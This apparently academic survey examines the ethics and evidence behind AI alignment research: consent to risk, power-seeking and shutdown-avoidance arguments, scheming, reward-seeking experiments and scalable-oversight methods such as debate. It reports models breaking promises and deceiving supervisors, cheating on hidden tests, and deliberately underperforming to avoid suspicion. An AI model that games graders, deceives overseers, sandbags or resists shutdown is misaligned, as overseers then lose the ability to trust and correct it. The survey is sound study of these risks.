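The remaining reply is that the public could authorise the risk. Häggström concedes that informed consent, as used in medicine, does not suit large engineering projects. If everyone has a veto, no large project can go ahead, and if they don't, some people bear risks they have refused. He asks instead for democratic consent, through elections in which AI risk is a central issue and voters understand it. Such a vote would make a launch more legitimate, but the losing side would still not have consented. American voters also could not authorise a risk to the rest of the world, since Americans make up only about 4% of the world's population. Häggström therefore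 wants American regulation first and binding international agreements after it.

### Whose claims an aligned system should respect

A developer could remove every risk of takeover and still build a system that mistreats people on its owner's orders. Rights theorists therefore care about what an aligned system is aligned *with*, and some doubt that engineers can leave that question until later. In *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, Gabriel (2020) examines what he calls the "simple thesis", that researchers can solve the technical problem first and add whatever values they like afterwards.

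His doubt comes from reinforcement learning, which trains a system by trial and error to collect as much numerical reward as possible. A utilitarian also tries to produce the largest total of something, so the method and the theory have the same structure. Rights fit less well because they limit what anyone may do in pursuit of a total. Suppose a designer gives a system one point for each person it helps and takes away 1,000 points for each right it violates. The system will gain by violating a right whenever doing so helps more than 1,000 people. A larger penalty only raises that number.

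Engineers can design a system to maximise reward within fixed constraints. Gabriel considers this perhaps the most promising approach, but notes that somebody must specify the constraints completely in advance and that systems tend to satisfy them only approximately. He also mentions "quantilizers", systems designed to be indifferent among a top tier of good outcomes rather than to seek the best one. These might suit people who think morality requires only that everyone has enough.

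Gabriel presents all this as a possibility, and part of it is out of date. He observed that Kantian and contractualist theories require an agent to understand what a reason is, which most systems could not do in 2020. Language models now discuss reasons fluently, and developers train them on principles written in ordinary English. It is still hard to get a system to follow its principles under pressure. Vaid's agents had clear written instructions not to cheat, and 94% of them cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted.

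In *A Matter of Principle?*, Gabriel and Keeling (2025) argue that two common goals for AI, following human intentions and being helpful, honest and harmless, give too little guidance when several parties are involved. They also argue that neither goal takes seriously the need to justify a system to the people it affects. For example, software that screens tenants may do exactly what the landlord intends, but the applicants also have claims, and "be helpful" does not settle whom to help. Gabriel and Keeling propose that systems should follow principles produced by a fair process. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) similarly looks to public deliberation for principles that define what each party may claim.

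People may never agree on such principles, but *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) argues that they are far more likely to agree on rules than on a way to rank every possible outcome or compare everyone's preferences. Current methods are still far from this standard. In *Moral Disagreement and the Limits of AI Value Alignment*, Schuster and Kilov (2025) examine three: collecting moral judgments from crowds, training on people's ratings of a model's answers, and training a model to follow a written list of principles. They find that none of these gives a model's answers enough justification or political legitimacy on questions where reasonable people disagree.

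### Whether a rule-following AI would be safer

It may seem to follow that developers should build AI that obeys rights-based rules itself. D’Alessandro (2024), in *Deontology and safe artificial intelligence*, argues that such a system could be very dangerous. Deontology is the family of theories, rights-based ones among them, on which some acts are wrong even if they have the best results. D'Alessandro assumes that developers can install any moral rules they choose, and asks what a powerful system might do with the common rule that harming people is much worse than failing to benefit them. The reasoning could go like this:

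1. Having a child creates someone who will experience both pain and pleasure.
2. Causing the pain is a harm, and causing the pleasure is a benefit.
3. Harm is permissible only if the benefits are dramatically greater.
4. In a typical life, they are not dramatically greater.
5. Having children is therefore wrong.

A contractualist version of the argument starts from the fact that nobody consents to being born and concludes that creating people wrongs them. Most people would take this conclusion as evidence against the theory, but D'Alessandro warns that an AI might act on it. If the system expected people to use it to settle the galaxy, it might decide that disabling ten billion people now was a smaller wrong than helping to create 10<sup>23</sup> people later. Or it might persuade everyone to stop having children. D'Alessandro cites the philosopher Elizabeth Finneron-Burns, who found no obvious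 contractualist objection to extinction that people choose freely.

A system that refused to add up harms would be dangerous in another way, because it might treat a million deaths as no worse than one. Some philosophers suggest settling such choices by a lottery weighted by the number of people at risk on each side. A system that used this method would choose human extinction over the death of half of humanity one time in three.

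Adding strict safety rules does not easily solve the problem. A ban on any act that might cause serious harm would leave the system unable to act, because even an ordinary act like making toast carries some risk of serious harm. If the ban covers only risks above a threshold, the system has no guidance when every option exceeds it, even if one would kill a thousand people and another would kill everyone.

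The disasters D'Alessandro describes require a system that applies one theory without doubt and has the power to override everyone else. He does not estimate how likely that is, and he still thinks deontological rules are worth studying for more limited systems such as chatbots. He is warning about what to build into an AI, which does not weaken the rights-based case against reckless developers. Someone can insist that developers need the public's permission and also prefer an AI that accepts correction to one that enforces a moral theory. D'Alessandro would put safety ahead of moral alignment when the two conflict and the possible harm is catastrophic. One of his reasons is that people can usually reverse a safety measure but cannot reverse extinction. That reason holds whether or not future generations count.

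### Which research the view supports

A contractualist can say that Arthur should treat the ten patients and that a developer should not launch until alignment researchers have done more work, because the developer would be creating the danger and Arthur did not. On this view, developers owe much alignment research to the people they put at risk, as a carmaker owes its customers crash tests. They would still owe it even if malaria nets saved more lives per dollar.

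Rights-based ethics strongly supports evaluations and scalable oversight, because a developer cannot justify a risk to anyone without knowing roughly how large it is. It also changes what counts as success. An average failure rate of 0.1% would not satisfy a contractualist if the rate were 5% for one group of patients, and pleasing the user would not be enough if the system wronged someone else. Laws that require human oversight or give people a right to an explanation already protect some third parties. If AI systems turned out to have moral status, they would have claims too.

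Rights theorists have no special insight into how likely a model is to hide its goals or which technique would reveal them. They also have little to say about theoretical work on systems that nobody is building yet, since no developer is exposing anyone to them. A funder would need another reason to support that work, such as a forecast that the systems will arrive soon or a concern for the far future.

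## Whether advanced AI will seek power

Almost anyone who expects AI systems to be able to take control from people soon has a reason to support alignment research, whatever they think about future generations. Sceptics reject that forecast on empirical grounds. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) quotes Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute, who told a newspaper in 2024 that the idea of AI escaping control and destroying humanity was very unlikely and speculative.

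Even the complaint that talk of extinction distracts from present harms consists mostly of factual claims. Swoboda and colleagues reconstruct it as the claim that such talk increases hype and investment, lets technology executives dominate policy debates, and turns the attention of companies and politicians to future systems. They find no evidence that this talk caused the boom in AI investment, which the success of ChatGPT explains more simply.

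### Carlsmith's six premises

*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith 2021) is the most influential full statement of the forecast. Carlsmith, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy, breaks the takeover scenario into six premises about the world by 2070 and gives each a probability, assuming that the premises above it are true. The short labels in the table are Thorstad's.

| Premise | Kind | Probability |
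|---|---|---|
| Possibility: developers can afford to build AI that makes plans, understands how power works, and beats the best people at tasks that bring power, such as science, strategy or persuasion | Factual | 65% |
| Incentives: they have strong reasons to build it | Factual | 80% |
| Alignment Difficulty: it is much harder to build such systems so that they never seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that would, but still look attractive to use | Factual | 40% |
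| Power-Seeking: some systems in use seek power in unintended ways and do more than $1 trillion of damage | Factual | 65% |
| Disempowerment: this grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | Factual | 40% |
| Catastrophe: that loss is an existential catastrophe | Moral | 95% |

Multiplying the probabilities gives about 5%. In May 2022 Carlsmith raised his estimate to more than 10%. He warns readers not to rely on either figure. Optimistic and pessimistic inputs gave results from about 1% to about 40%, and his own central estimate varied between 1% and 10% depending on his mood.

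Only the last premise is a moral claim, and it concerns the kind of loss that longtermists care about most. Leaving it out raises the total probability only from 5.1% to 5.4%, so nearly all the uncertainty is about what AI systems will be like and what people will do with them.

People with other moral views can also replace the premise with one of their own. Someone who counts only the living can object that they or their children would lose control of their lives. Carlsmith chose 2070 partly because he and many of his readers should expect to live to see whether he was right. A rights theorist can object that nobody agreed to the takeover. Carlsmith similarly says that sharing power with AI might eventually be the right path, but that people should choose it deliberately. Longtermists could also disagree about the premise, since one who thought the victorious AIs would have good lives might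 not consider the takeover a great loss.

### The theorem about shutdown

Alignment Difficulty and Power-Seeking both draw on instrumental convergence, the idea that some things are useful for almost any goal, such as staying switched on or having money and computing power.

Alexander Turner and colleagues tried to make this precise in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2021). In one example, an agent in a tiny virtual world makes an irreversible choice to enter a room on the left, enter a room on the right, or shut down. After shutdown, it stays in a single state forever. In the right-hand room, it can move between two positions and stay in either indefinitely. The left-hand room is slightly worse because the agent cannot stay in one of the positions.

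A reward function is a list of scores, one for each state the agent can be in. Turner and colleagues work out what "most" reward functions favour by taking any such list and shuffling the scores among the states. An agent that cares mainly about the long run heads for the highest-scoring state in which it can remain. If we leave out the left-hand room, there are six ways to assign scores of 1, 2 and 3 to shutdown and the two positions in the right-hand room. The 3 lands in the right-hand room in four of them and on shutdown in two, so the agent avoids shutdown in two-thirds. If the room had 99 positions, the agent would avoid shutdown in 99% of the shuffles.

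Turner and colleagues proved more generally that if one choice leaves open a copy of every future that another leaves open, at least as many shuffles of the rewards favour the first as the second, however much the agent discounts the future. Shutdown leaves only one future open, so most shuffles favour avoiding it. They conjectured, without much argument, that such agents would tend to gather resources at the expense of others, but they did not prove that the agents would harm anyone.

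### Thorstad's objections

*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* grants that power is useful but disputes that this is enough to predict an AI takeover. Thorstad points out that money would help him achieve many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. Predicting a takeover requires showing that AI systems will want power so much, and care so little about the consequences, that they would permanently disempower humanity to get it. Thorstad calls this claim Catastrophic Goal Pursuit and argues that the leading arguments do not establish it.

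Examples of AI systems with slightly wrong goals do not establish that advanced AI will seek power. Researchers trained one simple agent to open chests with keys, and it kept collecting keys and ignored the chests. A system that placed slightly too much value on people drinking green tea would also be misaligned, but that would give it little reason to seek power.

One of Thorstad's objections concerns shutdown. Suppose designers replace the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states in which the agent does things like count sheep and from which it can never return. If Dreamland is large enough, Turner's theorem now favours going there over entering either room. Anyone who treats the theorem as a forecast should therefore conclude that designers can make AI safe by adding enough harmless states. A sensible reply is that a clever agent would regard all those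 states as much the same as being switched off. But then the number of available states does not predict what the agent will do, and the original argument about shutdown depended on that number.

He also doubts that we can learn much about any real agent by shuffling its values. Suppose a man values helping an old woman across the road at 1 and robbing her at −100. If those numbers were swapped, he would rob her. If blackmail and murder were added to his options, most shuffles would favour a crime, but the man himself would be no more likely to commit one. The man's values came from his upbringing, and developers likewise shape an AI's values by training it. If training works tolerably well, most of the shuffled versions of the AI are unlikely to exist.

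This is a good objection to using the theorem as a forecast, although it leaves open what values training does produce. Victoria Krakovna and János Kramár tried to fill that gap in 2023. They considered all the goals that would have earned an agent the same rewards in training, and proved under simplifying assumptions that an agent with one of these goals would probably avoid shutdown in a new situation. Their result still depends on treating these goals as roughly equally likely, an assumption Thorstad disputes.

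### How much of the idea survives

Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, responds to an earlier version of Thorstad's criticism and defends what he calls a grain of truth in the claim that AI will seek power. He assumes an agent whose goals we know nothing about, but which maximises expected utility, meaning that it weights how much it values each outcome by that outcome's probability. He measures the agent's power by the range of probabilities it can bring about. If one position offers everything another does and more, the agent is more likely than not to choose it. If the better position extends the agent's options in every direction, the agent is almost certain to choose it, and will even take a small risk to reach it.

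Real choices are rarely so clear, because gaining one option usually means losing another. Suppose the world can turn out in four ways. In one position, the agent can veto any one outcome, leaving the other three equally likely. In another, it can boost any one outcome to a 1/2 chance, leaving the others at 1/6 each. An agent that only wants to avoid one outcome prefers the veto, which rules that outcome out. An agent that wants only one outcome prefers the boost, which gives it a 1/2 chance of success instead of 1/3. Tarsney uses cases like this to prove that no complete ranking of positions by power can predict what an agent with unknown goals will choose.

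He thinks the idea is most useful for predicting agents that have a good chance of near-total power, since an agent that can bring about any outcome can get the one it likes best. It is much less predictive in a world of many competing powers, where trying to take control is dangerous and means giving up a quiet life. One agent's power also doesn't always reduce another's. If everyone in a group of friends would accept anyone else's choice of pizza toppings, each of them has complete power over the toppings.

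Tarsney does not claim that developers will produce AI with random goals, and he is unsure whether alignment will be hard. Neither he nor Thorstad settles how likely takeover is, which depends on how training shapes an AI's goals and how much power people let it acquire.

### AI as a normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, focus on how much power AI will acquire. In their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they expect AI to transform the economy over decades, as electricity did, because organisations change slowly and are cautious where mistakes could do serious harm. They argue that even a very capable system controls only what people connect it to, and that people won't trust it with important work until it has done well on less important work. A system so literal-minded that it would seize the world's resources to make paperclips would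 have failed at ordinary jobs long before anyone gave it that much power.

In Carlsmith's terms, they mainly doubt Power-Seeking and Disempowerment. They still regard deception by AI as an important engineering problem, and they favour audits, monitoring, strict limits on what each system can access, and automatic cut-offs when something goes wrong. They also want governments to fund research on risks, collect incident reports and strengthen defences such as cybersecurity. They oppose restricting powerful AI to a few companies, partly because a failure at one of them would then do more damage.

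### Evidence from models in training

Thorstad checked language models himself by talking to GPT-4o, which he admitted was far from the best model available. He asked it to imagine being a superintelligent computer whose only aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, and asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons. This suggests that language models can understand what people mean by an instruction, but it is weak evidence about what they will do when they expect a reward for doing something else.

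Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, tested that directly. Developers train many models with a grader, an automated process that scores each answer. As long as the grader rewards what the developers want, nobody can tell from behaviour alone whether a model is following the developers or the grader. The researchers therefore set the two against each other:

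1. They trained one copy of a model on thousands of invented articles, memos and transcripts in which the grader rewards finishing the task at all costs, while OpenAI's leadership insists on honesty.
2. They trained another copy on documents that reversed these preferences.
3. They gave both copies the same programming job. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, and then choose between keeping its promise and finishing the job.

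The researchers did this with versions of OpenAI's o3 from early and late in one long run of reinforcement learning. The late version broke its promise 87% of the time when the documents described the grader as rewarding completion, and 9% when they described it as rewarding honesty. The early version's rates were 40% and 24%. The same pattern appeared in a task that tempted the model to falsify reports to a regulator. In one transcript that the researchers picked out, the model called its plan "explicit deception" in its written reasoning and went ahead with it.

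They also used harmless preferences, such as single or double quotation marks in code. Over 14 sets of tasks, later versions of the model increasingly followed the preference attributed to the grader over those attributed to users, OpenAI's leadership or an invented European law. The results changed much less when the documents set two of those three against each other. Training had therefore made the model more responsive to graders in particular, not simply to authority in general.

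The study's versions of o3 came from a run without safety training, so they were not the model that OpenAI sold. The trend was clear in two of the four main sets of programming tasks and mixed in the others. The method also partly failed a check, because a model that the researchers had deliberately trained to please users still leaned slightly towards the grader on three of four tests. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, December 2026) reports an attempt to repeat the study on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, in which the effect did not appear. Following the grader may therefore depend on the model or on how its developers train it.

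Other researchers are trying to explain when such habits spread. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) uses the Price equation from evolutionary biology, which describes how a trait becomes more common when the animals that carry it leave more offspring. In training, high-scoring answers take the place of offspring. In a toy simulation, a trait that had no effect on the reward still spread if it tended to accompany good answers, and became rarer if it tended to accompany bad ones.

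Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, offers a way to measure the separate pressures that make a trait more or less common. Their framework predicts that more varied training, with the same computing power, favours strategies that work across all tasks. Working out what the grader rewards can earn reward on every kind of puzzle, while a trick for one kind earns reward only on that kind. In the toy model in *Physics of RL*, enough variety in training makes reward-seeking dominant even if it is very rare at the start. Developers usually correct a bad habit by training on more varied examples, which could therefore also encourage reward-seeking.

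### What the evidence does to the estimates

These studies partly answer Thorstad, who asked for a reason to expect seriously wrong goals in systems that understand human morality. Reinforcement learning might produce such goals. The late version of o3 knew that it was breaking a promise, so better understanding would not have prevented this. But breaking a promise about an editing tool is far less serious than disempowering humanity, and a system that seeks high scores might seek nothing beyond them. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* describes how such motives could lead to a takeover, but calls its own analysis speculative.

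The results are also a problem for Narayanan and Kapoor, who rely on AI systems earning trust through a good record. A model that behaves well because it expects a grader to check will have an excellent record on work that people check, but that record is weak evidence of how it will behave on work they cannot check.

People can still reach very different overall probabilities using Carlsmith's premises. Someone who now treats Possibility and Incentives as certain, and keeps his other original numbers, gets about 10%. Doubling Alignment Difficulty to 80% in light of the o3 results raises this to about 20%. A sceptic could accept both changes but put Power-Seeking at 10% and Disempowerment at 1%, which gives less than 0.1%. On Greaves and MacAskill's assumptions about what alignment research achieves, a donor who counts only people alive today would clearly prefer the research at the top of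 this range and malaria nets at the bottom.

### An AI's long-term goals and a person's longtermism

Discussions of takeover often refer to AI systems with long-term goals, which can sound like a longtermist idea. *Scheming AIs* (Carlsmith, 2023) defines a schemer as an AI that performs well in training to gain power later for itself or other AIs. A schemer has to understand that it is in training and know what the training rewards. It has to care about something that happens after the current episode, the period over which training pushes it to get results. It also has to treat high scores now as a way for it or other AIs to gain power and so achieve that later goal.

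The outcome a scheming AI wants could be as little as a month away. A system that wanted one company to have the highest sales next year could scheme without caring about people in the distant future, or about people at all. Whether a person worries about scheming also doesn't depend on whether they are a longtermist. Someone who gives future generations no weight can still fear being killed by a scheming AI, and a committed longtermist can think scheming is unlikely.

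Carlsmith puts the chance of scheming at about 25% for a model that developers train by standard methods on long and varied real-world tasks, if the model is goal-directed, aware of its situation and somewhat more capable than humans. He thinks that training on shorter tasks could lower the risk, but developers have commercial reasons to train on long ones, since customers will pay for an AI that can pursue a business plan for a year.

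A model that follows its grader may want the score for its own sake and have no plans beyond the episode, in which case it is not a schemer. Carlsmith finds schemers more frightening because they have the most reason to hide their motives and to sabotage safety work on later systems. Højmark and colleagues' measure does not distinguish wanting approval for its own sake from wanting it as a means to something else, so the o3 results are not evidence of scheming in particular.

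### What a sceptic can accept

Someone who thinks AI takeover is impossible can still accept Carlsmith's premises up to and including Power-Seeking. His original figures then give a 13.5% chance of more than $1 trillion in damage (about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina) by 2070, or an expected loss of at least $135 billion. Before any discounting for delay, the $10 billion that Shulman and Thornley allot to AI safety and governance would pay for itself if it prevented about 7% of that loss.

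A sceptic who finds even those figures too high can look at what models have already done. Højmark and colleagues cite a test by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI, in which OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol slipped code into its intermediate submissions to extract information about a task's hidden tests. They also cite Anthropic's report that a Claude Mythos model gained unauthorised access to the correct answers and then handed in deliberately worse work, because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". Such behaviour is a problem for a business that uses the model to write its payroll software, whether or not AI ever seeks power.

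This gives the sceptic reasons to fund graders that are harder to fool, monitoring of models in use, and research on which kinds of training make cheating spread. They would care less about whether a far more capable system would resist shutdown, and would want tests of dangerous abilities mainly because criminals might use those abilities. They could judge the research by how often a model cheats when nobody is checking, how much each case costs, and whether preventing it costs less.

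## Supervising work that people cannot easily check

Counting how often a model cheats requires someone who can recognise cheating. Cheating is easy to recognise when a program names the test inputs it expects, but hard when the work is too long or specialised for anyone to check. This also affects training, because developers train models on ratings of their answers. If a wrong answer can fool the raters, training rewards the model for fooling them, which scalable oversight is meant to prevent.

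The simplest approach is to have a second model criticise the first model's work. In 2024 OpenAI trained a model called CriticGPT to point out mistakes in code. It caught more planted bugs than paid human reviewers did, but it also reported bugs that did not exist. Someone who reads a critique therefore still has to decide whether it is right, without seeing a reply from the model that wrote the code.

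### Debate

Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed in 2018 that two AIs should argue in front of a human judge. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, describe how this could work for a large set of changes to a program:

1. One AI writes the changes.
2. A second AI claims that a particular function returns the wrong value for a certain input.
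3. The first AI traces the function through that input and defends the value.
4. The second AI disputes a single step, where the function calls a library of standard code.
5. The first AI cites the library's documentation.
6. The second AI answers that the live system runs a different version of the library.
7. A person looks up the version and rewards whichever AI was right.

The person settles the dispute without reading the rest of the code. If each exchange narrows a claim to one of ten parts, six exchanges reduce a million-step argument to a single step.

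The 2018 proposal included a result from complexity theory, the study of how much time or memory problems require. The result treats the judge as an algorithm with limited time. A judge who reads one side's written argument can settle any problem in NP, a class of problems whose solutions are quick to check, such as sudoku. The same judge can settle any problem in PSPACE, a class researchers believe is much larger, after a debate between two perfect players. A typical PSPACE problem is whether the first player can force a win in a complicated board game. A written proof would have to cover every possible reply and might be too long for anyone to read. In a debate, each AI plays one side of the game and the judge looks only at the final position.

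### Arguments that hide their flaw

The 2018 result assumes that both debaters have unlimited computing power. With real debaters, a dishonest one can break an easy question into parts so difficult that the honest one cannot find the false part, even if both know one exists. Researchers call this the obfuscated arguments problem. It arose unplanned in experiments that Beth Barnes reported in 2020.

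Suppose a dishonest debater claims that a 600-digit number is prime, when it is the product of two large primes. The debater splits the claim into a hundred smaller ones, each that no factor lies in a certain range. A quick standard test shows that the number is not prime, so at least one of the smaller claims must be false. But the honest debater has to identify which one, and finding a factor usually takes far longer than running the test, while a random guess would be wrong about 99 times in 100.

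A 2024 proposal avoids the problem by making debaters write out the whole argument. In the programming example, the first AI would have to document how and why every piece of the code works, which gives up most of the efficiency that debate offers.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues instead give the debaters different jobs. A prover breaks the problem into smaller claims, and an estimator says how likely each one is to be true. The prover then picks a claim and argues that its estimate is too high or too low, and they repeat the process on that claim. If neither can find a mistake in the estimates, the estimator wins. For the 600-digit number, the estimator can give each range a 99% chance of containing no factor, which means expecting one of the hundred claims to be false. The dishonest prover doesn't know where the factor is either, so she can't show that any particular estimate is wrong.

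This defence also defeats some honest arguments. If the number really were prime, each of the hundred claims would be certain, but the difference between 99% and 100% may be too small for an honest prover to establish. She would have to find a sturdier argument, perhaps by relying on the quick test. Brown-Cohen and colleagues call an argument stable if small changes in the probabilities of its parts do not have large effects on the truth of the whole. They prove two things:

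- An honest prover with a stable argument can win against any dishonest estimator.
- An honest estimator can win on average against a dishonest prover, with comparable computing effort, even if the prover's argument is unstable.

The procedure therefore rejects some true claims, but an unstable argument does not help a dishonest prover win.

The main theorem in an earlier version was wrong because it defined stability by how likely one claim is given others, rather than by how likely each claim is on its own. Three of the authors found the error, and the July 2026 version corrects it.

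*When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) warns that honest debaters can still disclose information they should not, for example by quoting a customer's private records to win a point. Also, most debate experiments have used language models as both debaters and judges. They show some gains in accuracy on standard questions, but they are limited evidence of how much debate helps a human judge.

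### Training a strong model with a weak teacher

People may eventually have to train systems that have more knowledge than they do. Researchers imitate this with two models. A small "teacher" labels a set of examples, with some mistakes, and a larger "student" is trained on those labels. They hope the student will use what it learned in earlier training to do better than its teacher.

The usual measure is the *performance gap recovered*, or PGR:

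PGR = (student's score − teacher's score) / (ceiling − teacher's score)

The ceiling is the score the student reaches when it trains on correct labels. Suppose the teacher scores 60, the ceiling is 90, and the student reaches 80 with the teacher's labels. The student has recovered 20 of the 30 missing points, so its PGR is two-thirds. A PGR of 0 means that the student only matched its teacher, and 1 means that it reached the ceiling despite the teacher's mistakes.

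In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (2026), Wen, Qiu and colleagues used a task in which models predict which of two chatbot replies people prefer. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four earlier methods, including one that trains the student to write critiques for its teacher, and their best PGR was 0.23. Nine Claude agents then reached 0.97 in five days, at a cost of about $18,000. If the teacher scored 60 and the ceiling were 90, the student would score about 67 with the researchers' best result and 89 with the agents'.

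The agents' result is less useful for supervising superhuman systems than it looks. They could submit unlimited predictions to a server that scored them against the correct answers, and they used those scores to choose their methods. Nobody would have the correct answers to questions beyond human ability. The agents also exploited accidental patterns. In a set of maths problems, for example, they found that the most common answer was often right, which let them score well without learning from the teacher.

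Their best method also worked on maths and coding, while another worked on maths but failed on coding. When the researchers tried one of the leading methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's own training infrastructure, the gain was half a point, too small to distinguish from noise. Wen and colleagues suspect they failed to draw out what the model knew, and had not yet tried richer ways of questioning it.

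### How oversight scales

Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, asked what happens as the overseen system pulls further ahead of its overseer. They used Elo scores, the ratings that chess players use. In chess, a player rated 400 points below an opponent can expect to win about one point in eleven. Engels and colleagues set models of different abilities against each other in four games and fitted curves to the results. They then estimated how often oversight would succeed across a 400-point gap in general ability:

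| Game | Estimated success rate |
|---|---|
| Debate | 51.7% |
| Mafia, a party game about detecting hidden enemies | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code, about finding deliberate flaws in programs | 10.0% |
| Wargames | 9.4% |

The rates fall further for stronger systems. This is a serious problem for the popular plan of trusting a modest model to oversee a stronger one, then trusting that one to oversee the next. Even in the debate game, oversight would fail about half the time. The results suggest that success depends heavily on the kind of task, and that success in debate is weak evidence about catching sabotage in code. They don't predict how often a reviewer would miss an honest mistake, because the contests are against an opponent that is trying to win.

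### Research with and without an answer key

People can check some work no matter how capable its author is. A proof checker such as Lean is a program that confirms each step of a mathematical proof follows from the rules. If an AI writes a proof too long for anyone to follow, the checker can still verify it, and people only have to make sure that the formal statement means what they intended. Alignment research rarely consists of formal proofs, but parts of it have tests that serve a similar purpose.

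*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) covers ten faults that researchers can already measure, including deception, sycophancy (giving in to a user's mistaken belief) and obeying disguised harmful requests. Teams of five Claude agents proposed ways to retrain small models, tried each for about half an hour on one processor, and saw the resulting scores. For all ten faults, the best method also improved the model on a test that the agents had never seen.

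Twenty-eight experienced safety researchers also proposed methods, with up to eight hours each. Their proposals covered seven of the faults, and the agents' best method beat the best human one on all seven. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison favours the agents. The people could not revise their ideas after seeing a score, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts. A monitor found cheating in 39 of the agents' 1,601 attempts. In most of these, an agent resubmitted the same method to try to get a higher score by chance.

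The agents could improve only what somebody had already learned to measure. They would have no score to improve for a new kind of fault, or for one that appears only after days of work. Someone has to decide which faults to look for and which research to pursue, and those decisions can't be checked against known answers.

Baig, Joren and Benton (2026), in *TASTE*, tested whether AI can make such choices. They asked safety researchers to score AI-written research proposals from 1 to 5, discuss their disagreements in pairs, and revise their scores. Before the discussions, the researchers agreed with one another an estimated 53% of the time, barely above chance. Baig and colleagues then kept only 92 pairs of proposals in which a confident judge had scored one proposal at least two points above the other. They estimate that other researchers would agree with those choices 77% of the time. The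 best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with them 60% of the time, with a margin of error of about ten points, and almost no model did clearly better than chance.

Baig and colleagues found that Claude Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance on *TASTE*, although both were among the strongest models on general tests of AI agents.

A low score may mean poor judgment, or only that a model's preferences differ from those of this group of researchers. A reader of the *TASTE* announcement on LessWrong doubted that either the people or the models had enough resources to form a considered opinion. *IdeaTaste* (2026), which tests whether models can predict the research that a field goes on to do, acknowledges the same limit, since it measures agreement with what people chose and they may have overlooked better ideas.

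Another approach is to run the experiments and examine the results. Kanke (2026), in *rTaste*, had six models propose and rank 415 small experiments based on seven papers about language processing. A separate program attempted every experiment, and three AI auditors judged the results. A model's first choice was the auditors' favourite more often than a random pick would have been, but Kanke could not show that it was better than the experiment the model had proposed first. The auditors were also models, so the reliability of their judgments is in doubt too.

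*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis et al., 2026) argues that people's approval of research they can't properly evaluate doesn't show that it is correct, and that a mistake running through many studies could lead a developer to release a misaligned system. The paper describes two ways forward. Developers can train AI research agents on easier tasks and hope that good behavior carries over to harder ones, which requires predicting how the agents will behave on work that developers can't score. They can also break hard tasks into parts that people can judge, as debate tries to do.

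### Present-day reasons for oversight

Anyone who uses AI for skilled work already has this problem on a smaller scale. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on real tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the standard the group sets for its employees. A manager therefore has to check the work, and if checking takes as long as doing it, the model saves no time.

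The hardest errors to catch often leave no trace. A programmer can run a new function but may not notice that it fails on one rare input. A doctor who reads an AI summary of a patient's history cannot see that it left out an allergy. A lawyer can look up every case a brief cites and still miss the precedent it should have cited. Better critics and debates would help all three and protect people who are alive now.

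A further reason is Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, which requires providers to design "high-risk" systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseer must be able to understand a system's limits, guard against trusting it automatically, override its output and stop it. The purpose is to protect health, safety and fundamental rights, so the requirement does not depend on a premise about the far future.

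The EU AI Act's human oversight duty, Article 14, does not apply yet. It was due to start on 2 August 2026 for systems used in areas such as recruitment, credit scoring, education and policing, but amendments already in force moved that date to 2 December 2027, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). For AI built into medical devices, machinery and other regulated products, the date is 2 August 2028. Holistic AI's *The EU AI Act's deadline moved to 2027. Yours didn't* lists human oversight among the postponed duties. Article 14 will cover tools that help judges interpret the law, but not ordinary code assistants or most tools that private lawyers use. It also gives no method for recognising wrong output, which a person needs to be able to do to use the power to stop a system well.

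### The verdict on each part

The table applies the four-part test to a longtermist funder who supports scalable oversight to prevent an AI takeover.

| Part | The longtermist funder's version | Present-generation view | Rights-based view | Sceptical view |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding | The debate theorems and the measured results | Stands | Stands | Stands |
| Motivation | People must be able to supervise systems that might take control | Stands | Stands | Stands |
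| Priority | Above most other causes | Less weight | Stands for developers | Less weight |
| Success criterion | Superhuman systems cannot get dangerous work past their overseers | Changes target | Changes target | Changes target |

The findings are proofs and counts, so they stand without longtermist premises. *TASTE* is the hardest case because it treats people's preferences as the correct answers, but the truth of "Fable 5 agreed with these researchers 60% of the time" doesn't depend on anyone's values. The motivation for the research doesn't need longtermist premises either, because people already depend on work they cannot fully check. Someone sceptical about AI takeover can support the research for the sake of patients and software users.

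The priority of research on supervision depends partly on who else will fund it. Companies that sell coding agents profit from catching bugs, so a sceptical donor may see little need to add to their budgets. A donor who counts only living people has a stronger reason to give if they expect an AI takeover soon. On a rights-based view, developers owe this research to the people they endanger. Longtermists have the clearest reason to fund theory about systems that nobody sells yet.

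The success criterion changes most. Suppose a reviewer catches 95% of serious bugs. If an honest model makes one serious mistake in every 1,000 submissions, a bug gets through about once in 20,000 submissions. A model that wants to plant a bug, and has learned which kinds the reviewer misses, could succeed on its first attempt. A sceptic about scheming can judge oversight by how often honest mistakes get through, while anyone who fears scheming needs to know how well it catches deliberate bugs. People who fear scheming because of the harm to those alive today may accept more remaining risk than a longtermist would.

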